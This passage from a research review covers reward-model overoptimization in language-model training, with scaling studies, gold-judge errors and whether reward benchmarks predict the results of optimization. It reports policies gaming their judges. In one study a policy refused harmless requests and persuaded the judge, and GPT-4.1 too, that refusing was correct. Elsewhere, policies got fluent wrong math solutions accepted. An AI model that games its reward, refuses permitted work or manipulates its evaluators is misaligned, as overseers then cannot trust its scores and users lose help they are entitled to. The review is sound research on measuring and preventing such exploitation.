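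Policies also learned more slowly from the 1.3B proxies, so Coste and colleagues trained those policies for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000. If a comparison gives each reward model the same number of steps, a larger reward model could look safer merely because the policy has not moved as far.

Size has a similar effect in methods that need no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their gold score was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones. The 1B model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9B model was less prone to it and hardly overoptimized at all with one of the three methods. However, each model is both the policy and its own implicit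 reward model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of policy size from that of reward-model size.

The formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in $d$ both fit these results well. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed a square-root-logarithmic curve, which fits results from proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters well with a 70B gold model. The fall in $\beta$ with size is therefore probably more reliable than the exact shape of the curve.

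### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

All the proxies above output a single number or are implicit in the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used the gold-reward method to study generative reward models, or judges, of 0.6B to 14B parameters. The task was to write short stories, whose quality no program can check. The gold judge was a 32B model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had received more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs.

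The gold judge then labeled about 22,000 other pairs, and the researchers trained two kinds of smaller judges on its verdicts. Answer-only judges learned by imitation to output "A" or "B". Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs more often than the answer-only judges did.

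Raychev and colleagues trained policies with an online version of DPO. The policy writes two new stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. The policy then learns to make the preferred story more likely, and the process repeats with new stories. Every ten steps, the researchers saved a set of the policy's stories, which the gold judge compared with stories from other policies and other points in training. They converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

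The table shows how much higher the policy's best gold rating was with an answer-only judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size:

| Policy | Judge | Lead with answer-only judge (Elo points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 4B | -35 | -134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | -32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
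| 4B | 8B | 41 | -67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate judge trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The same thing happened with two checkpoints of one 4B reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier checkpoint trained the better policy.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Each setting has only one run per judge, and the intervals don't include variation between runs. Ratings can also change a lot in a few steps. In a related comparison, one policy's gold rating rose from 414 to 542 between steps 450 and 460, about as much as the average lead in the table (126 points). Averaging each run's five best ratings gives the same seven-to-one result, but if the two kinds of judge were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about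 7% of the time.

The experiment shows that ordinary overoptimization can occur with a reasoning judge. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4B policy's rating from its own 4B reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Across the eight settings, gold ratings fell from their peak to the end of training by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with answer-only judges. The experiment can't show that reasoning itself does harm, because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods.

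### Judges larger than the policy

In the same experiments, a 4B policy benefited from answer-only judges larger than itself. The average of its five best gold ratings rose from 1,467 with a 4B judge to 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. An 8B policy trained by a 4B judge did only a little better, at 1,645. Results also improved with larger reasoning judges, but less consistently, and the policy's rating was higher with the 8B judge (1,488) than with the 14B judge (1,437).

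The formula Raychev and colleagues fitted to all 16 runs adds 136 points per doubling of the judge's size for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. It has six coefficients for only 16 data points, so it is a rough description of their results and not a law. The actual gains were uneven, with 46 points added from 4B to 8B and 117 from 8B to 14B.

A higher peak also doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is harder to exploit. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, the researchers weakened the constraint that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The best gold rating was 1,122 at the weakest setting and 357 at the strongest, so at the usual setting the policy could probably have moved further and still improved. The gains from larger judges may arise partly because they guide the policy better while it is still improving, rather than because they are harder to exploit.

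### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy finds a reward model's flaws sooner, but they compared only two policy sizes, 1.2B and 6B. The 6B policy gained less from optimization because it started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for the two policies, with both a 12M and a 3B proxy. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts this result with older experiments in which more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more, getting a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

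Raychev and colleagues found a much clearer effect when they trained policies with a 4B reasoning judge. The two smallest policies reached their best gold rating near the end of training, while the 4B policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8B policy at around step 130. The 8B policy still had the highest peak. Larger policies may have exploited the judge sooner, or they may have learned more per step. Policy size alone can't explain the early peak, because the 8B policy trained with an answer-only judge didn't peak until step 450.

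In another study, larger policies exploited the reward less. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies of 2B to 32B parameters to answer questions about images. The rewards were simple scoring rules, and the policies had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A 235B judge counted how many of the trained policies' answers exploited the rule:

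| Scoring rule | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores only the form of the answer and favors refusals | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also checks for keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |

Under the cruder rule, the judge rated even the 32B policy's answers worse than those from before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. A small policy may rely on refusals because it can't answer many of the questions, which would make this test quite different from one where the flaws are hard to find. Together, the three studies don't support any general rule about policy size.

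### When the gold judge is wrong

Most of these experiments treat the score from a "gold" reward model as the truth, but that model makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect differences between the gold score and what people want. They also note that reward models' scores correlate substantially with one another. If the proxy and the gold model share an error, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, and the exploitation looks like an improvement.

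The earlier riddle may be an example. At n = 30,000, the proxy picked a sentence describing a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in and damages vehicles. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge", though most people would presumably prefer the latter.

A gold model and a proxy are more likely to share errors when they have a common origin. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) used a 13B gold model to test whether its new kind of reward model resists exploitation. The gold model had a different base model from the proxies, but it was trained on the same human preference data. If the annotators favored long answers, for example, the gold model and the proxies could both learn that preference, and the gold score wouldn't reveal the problem.

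Raychev and colleagues used only models from the Qwen3 family, and their gold judge is itself an answer-only judge. It might favor the policies of other answer-only judges because those judges share its quirks. The researchers therefore had a different model, with 235B parameters, compare the best stories from two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 17 of 40 comparisons with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. The total, 42 of 80, doesn't show which kind of judge is better.

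The second judge's results show a much smaller advantage than the gold judge's, if any. The gold ratings for those two settings predict about 27 and 33 wins out of 40, or 60 out of 80 in total. The second judge also belongs to the Qwen3 family and used different criteria, so it isn't necessarily more reliable. But the stories themselves give some reason to doubt the gold ratings. In the setting where both the policy and the judge had 4B parameters, 94% of the answer-only policy's best-rated stories began with the same line.

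A gold judge from another family doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters on its scores. All policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up overoptimized. As in earlier studies, larger judges generally led to a higher peak in gold score and a later decline, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent the decline.

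With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising to the end, which looks like the opposite of Raychev and colleagues' result, but the most successful policy had learned to exploit the gold judge as well as the smaller one. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it consistently declined harmless requests and persuaded the judge that declining was correct. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which is the judge in a popular benchmark and ranked this 8B policy above Gemini 2.5 in creative writing. Since GPT-4.1 is another OpenAI model, even a second judge might not have exposed the problem.

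A difference in training may explain why the two studies disagree. The reasoning judges in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Without that step, a 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge almost as well (85.1 instead of 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), but the policies it trained became overoptimized in the usual way. The gold judge used by Raychev and colleagues writes no reasoning, so their judges had none to imitate. This suggests that the method can mistake exploitation for success when a proxy copies the gold judge closely enough, because a policy that exploits the proxy will then exploit the gold judge too.

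### Tasks with answers that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can compare the policy's final answer with the known correct one, so no model is needed as the gold judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used this setup to train small policies on school mathematics problems. The judges that supplied the reward were general language models without special training. They were given the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly they favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was right.

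The table shows the results for a 0.5B policy that solved 33% of held-out problems at the start. Wang counted a solution as accepted if it scored above a threshold, set so that each judge accepted 80% of correct solutions before training.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
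| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less often. This is good evidence that the benefit of size found with gold models isn't just due to shared errors. But the three judges with 7B or 8B parameters accepted from 47% to 89% of wrong solutions, so family made a large difference too.

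The exploits were ordinary wrong solutions written in fluent prose. The Qwen 7B judge accepted one in which a 1.5B policy did every step correctly until the end, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Wang also tested whether a judge is safe as long as it is much more capable than the policy. The capability gap was wider between the 0.5B policy and the Qwen 3B judge than between a 1.5B policy and the Qwen 7B judge, yet the 0.5B policy reached the same level of exploitation about 2.6 times sooner. The judge's quality may therefore matter more than the gap, but the experiment is too small to settle the question.

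None of the policies became detectably more accurate, so this is exploitation without the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues observed. To test whether the judges had prevented improvement, Wang trained the same policies with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges had limited its progress. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance, so its lack of progress with the better judges is only weak evidence against them. However, the collapse to 2% or 9% with the smallest judges shows that training with them did harm.

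Gold labels contain errors even when answers are checkable, because a program has to find the final answer in the policy's text, and some policies changed how they presented it during training. Wang checked 300 solutions that a judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong, and found that 17 were correct. Twelve of these came from the 1.5B policy with the Qwen 7B judge, so the program's mistakes made one of the most robust judges look somewhat easier to fool than it was.

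## Whether benchmark scores predict the results of optimization

Running a benchmark takes much less compute than training a policy, so developers usually choose between reward models by benchmark score. To check whether this works, several teams have each scored a set of reward models on a benchmark, optimized a policy against each model, and calculated the correlation between the benchmark scores and the quality of the policies. The published correlations range from strongly positive to negative. Much of this variation comes from differences in which reward models the teams included and how hard they optimized.

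### Reward models trained on partly wrong labels

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8B Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. The reward models therefore differed in quality but not in size or family. Each served as the gold reward model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs. A proxy's accuracy was the share of RewardBench response pairs that it ranked in the same order as the gold model.

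To measure the outcome, Wen and colleagues used what they call the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized against the gold model with the same settings. Suppose the starting policy scores 1.0, optimizing against the gold model raises the score to 3.0, and optimizing against the proxy raises it to 2.2. The ratio is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6, so the proxy produced 60% of the improvement that the gold model did. A higher ratio is better, despite the name, and a negative ratio means optimizing against the proxy lowered the policy's gold score.

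Accuracy had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Both figures come from only ten reward models, reused across the 90 pairs.

Picking the most accurate proxy worked better than picking at random, but it did not reliably find the best one. Wen and colleagues ranked the resulting policy among the nine and averaged the reciprocal of its rank. Always picking the best proxy would give 1.0, and picking at random would give about 0.31. Picking by accuracy gave 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO.

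Proxies with similar accuracy could also lead to quite different policies. Wen and colleagues worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. They solved their equations numerically, but the solution has a simple form. If $a$ is the accuracy on random pairs, the share of any gain in proxy score that is also a gain in gold score is

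$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the number and not a policy. The share is 21% at an accuracy of 65%, 50% at 75% and 90% at 90%. Noise of this kind, as noted earlier, can't make the gold score fall.

Only some of the real proxies behaved this way. Gold scores hardly fell for any proxy when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but they fell for nearly all proxies when it was trained with 15% of the labels reversed. This happened even where the accuracy was similar, so accuracy on ordinary answers can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

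### Human votes on nine policies

The reward models in that experiment were artificial, and so was the gold score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used public reward models and had people judge the policies. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that a program has checked for correctness.

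To test which scores on the benchmark predict the results of optimization, Frick and colleagues chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the answer it scored highest on each prompt with another of the 16. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs and put the nine trained copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days.

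The table shows the results next to two of the benchmark's measures, both for hard prompts. "Individual votes" is the share of votes that the reward model agreed with. "Chatbot ranking" is the rank correlation between the reward model's and the voters' rankings of 20 chatbots.

| Reward model | Individual votes | Chatbot ranking | Policy's Arena score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
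| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models failed to improve the policy at all, including the largest. (The scores have a margin of error of about ten points.)

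Accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of the Arena score. The benchmark's correlation with the Arena score reached 0.77, and it rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest prompt categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training. Measures of how well a reward model ranks chatbots were the worst predictors, with correlations near zero.

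Skywork's 27B model illustrates why. Its ranking of the chatbots was closer to the voters' than that of any other reward model in the table, but it agreed with the fewest individual votes. A reward model can recognize which chatbots are better overall and still be unable to tell which of two answers from the same policy is better, which is the ability training depends on. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and rank correlation to choose a judge for comparing chatbots.

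RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. This doesn't show that a higher RewardBench score does harm, because all nine reward models came from the top of the RewardBench ranking, where the scores are close together. The positive correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain. With nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues found it by comparing many combinations of measures and categories.

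Part of the success may also come from a shared preference for certain styles. A baseline named NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just picks the longer answer, matched 59.8% of the votes on hard prompts, slightly more than Nemotron's 340B model. When Frick and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for style, the correlations with the vote-based measures fell slightly, while those with the correctness measures didn't change.

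DPO also gave these policies little opportunity to exploit the reward models, because each reward model scored answers from the starting policy once and did not score the answers the policy generated during training.

### Designing a mathematics test that predicts better

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to find out which features of a benchmark make it predictive. They used 14 public reward models, nine of them scalar models and five process reward models, and measured how well each one selected solutions to 500 mathematics problems with up to 1,024 samples per problem. They fitted the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues to the results and defined the "degree of overoptimization" as

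$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}.$$

$x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, $f$ is the gold curve, $g$ is the proxy curve, and $k$ is the largest $x$ tested. So $\gamma$ is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. Judging by the reported values, both curves show gold reward, for answers selected by the gold standard in $f$ and by the proxy in $g$. A reward model that selects as well as the gold standard has a $\gamma$ of 0, and one whose selections bring no improvement has a $\gamma$ of about 1. When the gold standard was the correctness of the final answer, $\gamma$ ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 across the 14 reward models for one of the two policies.

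Despite its name, $\gamma$ doesn't isolate overoptimization. Take an invented gold curve $f(x) = x(1.2 - 0.1x)$ and two invented proxies, up to a distance of 2.4 (about 860 samples):

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curve | $x(1.2 - 0.45x)$ | $0.48x$ |
| Gold reward at n = 15 | 0.80 (its peak) | 0.64 |
| Gold reward at n = 860 | 0.29 | 1.15 |
| $\gamma$ | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Proxy A selects well at first but then leads to severe overoptimization. Proxy B is mediocre throughout, but more samples always help. They have the same $\gamma$ because $\gamma$ measures the total improvement a proxy misses, whatever the cause.

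Kim and colleagues found that $\gamma$ corresponds closely to best-of-64 accuracy. On the same 500 problems this is almost true by definition, since both come from letting the reward model select among samples. The link with PPO is more informative, with an $r^2$ (the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a linear fit to the other) above 0.7.

Measuring $\gamma$ takes about 500,000 evaluations per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheaper test that would predict it. They compared 16 designs that differed in where the right and wrong solutions came from and how they counted successes. These are nine of them, with the $r^2$ between test score and $\gamma$ for two policies:

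| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Mistral 7B policy | Llama 3 8B policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a person | One, by GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, by GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a varied pool of models | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Same, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from the pool | 0.92 | 0.74 |
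| Same, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from the pool | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One by GPT-4o, in three styles | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three, from the pool | Three, from the pool (all must rank correctly) | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Three, from the pool | Three, from the pool (average over pairs) | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The first row copies the design of RewardBench's mathematics problems, and its scores barely predict $\gamma$. The human solutions average about 219 tokens and the machine-written ones about 407, so a reward model can pass by recognizing whether a human or a machine wrote the solution. An OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4B parameters scored 95.1% on this test, while Qwen's 7B process reward model scored 66.4%. But in best-of-64, the OpenAssistant model selected a correct solution 26.2% of the time and the Qwen model 52.8%. After GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions, the OpenAssistant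 model's test score fell to 20.2%.

Taking wrong solutions from many models did the most to make benchmark scores predict the results of optimization. Adding more wrong solutions helped further if they came from different models, but not if they were the same solution in different styles. Style variants, as in RM-Bench, are still useful for finding a bias towards length or formatting, but they don't show how often a reward model will misjudge the varied mistakes that policies make.

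Wen and colleagues also found that more answers per prompt improve the prediction, although by less. Using five answers instead of two raised the rank correlation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. When they held the number of human comparisons fixed, the advantage remained for best-of-n but mostly disappeared for PPO.

The last two rows of the table use the same solutions. The strict version, which requires every right solution to outscore every wrong one, predicts $\gamma$ better. But the average over pairs better predicts the Mistral policy's accuracy after PPO, with an $r^2$ of 0.83 compared with 0.74 for the strict version. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a single overrated answer can ruin best-of-n, from which they calculated $\gamma$, whereas PPO learns from many comparisons and depends on the signal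 being right on average. They conclude that a benchmark designed only to match $\gamma$ would itself be an example of Goodhart's law.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. These PPO runs used only ten reward models, and the resulting policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 problems. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about two percentage points. The difference between an $r^2$ of 0.74 and one of 0.83 could easily be due to chance, unlike the difference between 0.03 and 0.94.

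Kim and colleagues also tested the last design on programming and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. In both areas, it predicted results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. In safety, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the outcome, but a language model judged the safety answers and the results were unstable.

### RewardBench 2, best-of-16 and PPO

In the largest comparison, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select among 16 answers to each question from seven tests of mathematics, knowledge, coding and other skills. The reward models' average results across the tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality best predicted the average. They generated the answers with a fairly weak policy, an 8B-parameter Tulu 3 model, because stronger policies got so many of the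 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The correlation would presumably be lower for a strong policy on the same tests.

They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 of their own reward models. The policy's average over nine tests was 54.1 at the start. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy and its training prompts:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After best-of-16 | After PPO |
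| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same lineage and prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage and prompts, very low scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.)

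In the first row, the benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the policies differ by only 1.2. Once a matching reward model was reasonably good, a better benchmark score brought no further gain. The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but they barely improved the policy in PPO.

Even a small mismatch between the starting models of the reward model and the policy can matter. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 are both fine-tuned from the same 8B base model. One reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the same training data, learning rate and number of epochs as two built on Tulu 3, the policy's starting model. It scored at least nine points higher than either of them on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it reached only 56.4, while the policies trained with the other two reached 59.5 and 60.3.

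It is unclear why lineage matters so much. The reason may be that the reward models' scores had different scales, which would affect PPO but not best-of-n. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs for the mismatched reward models with a weaker penalty and the gap remained, which is some evidence against this explanation. Only three reward models differed from the policy in lineage, all from one family, so the size of the effect may differ for other families.

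The choice of reward models changes the correlation dramatically. These figures, calculated here from the individual results, show how the RewardBench 2 score relates to each outcome:

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 14, without the three very low scorers | 0.66 | -0.72 |
| 12 with the same lineage and prompts | 0.93 | 0.88 |
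| 9 with the same lineage and prompts, without the very low scorers | 0.72 | -0.26 |

Including three very bad reward models, some of which Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on reversed preferences, turns a strong negative correlation between benchmark score and PPO performance into a strong positive one. The benchmark is the same in all the rows. Other benchmarks would give similar results, since RM-Bench, RewardBench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with RewardBench 2 over these 17 models.

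The PPO scores also leave out most of what happens when a policy exploits its reward model, because Malik and colleagues recorded the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. A policy that peaked at 60 and then collapsed would count the same as one that stayed at 60.

### Checking a judge's reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two generative reward models with similar benchmark accuracy had very different effects on the policy trained with them. The accuracies of Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. A Qwen3-8B policy kept improving when it trained with Qwen3-14B. When it trained with RRM-32B, its reward rose steadily, but its results on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general ability got much worse.

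Their explanation is that a judge can pick the better answer for a bad reason. In one of their examples, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. One answer is better because it is kinder, but the judge picks it because it has a bulleted list. A benchmark counts this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write lists.

To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile the proper reasons for each correct verdict, then checked whether the judge's explanation mentioned the decisive ones. The fidelity score is the share of pairs with both the right verdict and the right reasons. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B was right on 74.7% of pairs, but 59.0% of these correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, so its fidelity score was 30.6%. Qwen3-14B was nearly as accurate, at 74.1%, but had a fidelity score of 44.5%.

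The first two rows below give the correlations that Lai and colleagues report between benchmark results and the average performance of the policies. They apparently cover seven judges. The other two rows, calculated here, leave out RRM-32B:

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, seven judges | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity score, seven judges | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
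| Accuracy, six judges | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, six judges | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Accuracy appears to be a poor predictor of the results of optimization, mostly because of one judge, RRM-32B. Without that judge, the fidelity score still predicts the results better than accuracy does, but the six remaining judges, all built on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, are not enough to establish how much better.

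Training results provide a better argument for checking a judge's reasons. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they also required the right reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%. Policies optimized with the original judge averaged 59.1, compared with 59.4 for the judge trained on verdicts alone and 61.7 for the one trained on reasons as well. The method only works for judges that write explanations, so it can't evaluate a scalar reward model. It also assumes that the written explanation reflects what determined the verdict.

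### Matching the benchmark to the purpose

A benchmark can also fail to predict an outcome because it tests for something else. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. For each of 2,830 questions about art, lifestyle or society, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's personal criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. On those criteria, human raters gave the first kind of answer average scores of at least 4.8 out of 5 and the second kind average scores below 1.5. On general helpfulness, the averages were much closer, at about 4.9 and 4.4.

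The best reward model chose the right answer 75.9% of the time in its best category. The main test gives the reward models no information about the user, so they can do better than chance only because personal criteria overlap with what most people want or the rejected answers are slightly worse in general. A low score doesn't prove that a reward model would fail to account for a user's wishes if they were included in its input.

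Ma and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate better with the results of both best-of-n and PPO than scores on earlier benchmarks for personalized reward models do. They use users' personal criteria both in the benchmark and to grade the policies' answers, so the two measure nearly the same thing. This makes the higher correlation less surprising, but a developer would want a benchmark that closely matches the outcome they care about.

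### Why best-of-n is easier to predict than PPO

Best-of-n uses a reward model much as a benchmark does, to rank a fixed set of answers that the reward model did not influence. Best-of-16 also stays close to the original policy. PPO changes the policy, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those in the benchmark. PPO also depends on the size of the score differences, not just their order, and theoretical work suggests that how much the scores vary affects how fast a policy learns.

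Wen and colleagues found some direct evidence for this account when they sorted answers by gold score and tested the proxies on different parts of the range. Best-of-n results were easiest to predict from comparisons of middling answers with poor ones. For PPO, comparisons of very good answers with middling ones worked better, presumably because PPO moves the policy further and the proxy then has to rank mostly good answers. Many benchmarks are poorly suited to predicting PPO results because their wrong answers are made plainly wrong so that nobody can dispute the label.

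Matching the benchmark's subject to the task also helped only with best-of-n. Accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. PPO trains one policy on all the prompts, so what the policy learns from one subject can affect its answers in another.

PPO results also depend on the learning rate, the KL penalty, the random seed and the choice of checkpoint. These add variation that no property of the reward model can predict. The variation matters more when the policies perform similarly, as they did for both Kim and colleagues and Malik and colleagues.

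### What the conflicting correlations have in common

| Study | Reward models | Optimizer | Benchmark measure | Correlation with outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Accuracy on RewardBench | 0.75 |
| | 10 | PPO | Accuracy on RewardBench | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Accuracy on human votes | 0.77 |
| | 9 | DPO | RewardBench score | Negative |
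| Kim and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Three right and three wrong solutions | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 score | 0.87 |
| | 17 | PPO | RewardBench 2 score | 0.72 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on three benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Fidelity score on three benchmarks | 0.92 to 0.96 |

(The figures for Kim and colleagues are the square roots of their $r^2$ values. Those for Wen and colleagues are rank correlations.)

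Benchmark scores correlate strongly with the results of optimization where the reward models range from very bad to good. The correlations are low or negative where a team compared only reward models that already scored well, or where one reward model had a problem that accuracy doesn't measure, such as a different lineage or choosing the right response for bad reasons. Both patterns fit the view that a benchmark can identify reward models that are too poor to use but is little help in predicting which of several good ones will train the best policy, which is the choice developers mostly face.

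Benchmark scores also correlate better with results when the benchmark resembles the way the reward model will be used. A benchmark built from human votes predicted other human votes better than RewardBench did. Similarly, a benchmark with wrong solutions from many models predicted how well reward models select among a policy's solutions better than one with wrong solutions from a single unusual model.

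None of the outcomes in the table directly measures exploitability. The normalised drop ratio and $\gamma$ combine exploitation with ordinary failures to improve, the DPO experiment gave the policies little chance to exploit the reward models, and the best PPO checkpoint comes from before any collapse. Even a correlation of 0.9 with one of these outcomes would show only that the benchmark predicts how much a reward model helps, not how easily a policy can exploit it.

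## What theory says about accuracy and exploitation

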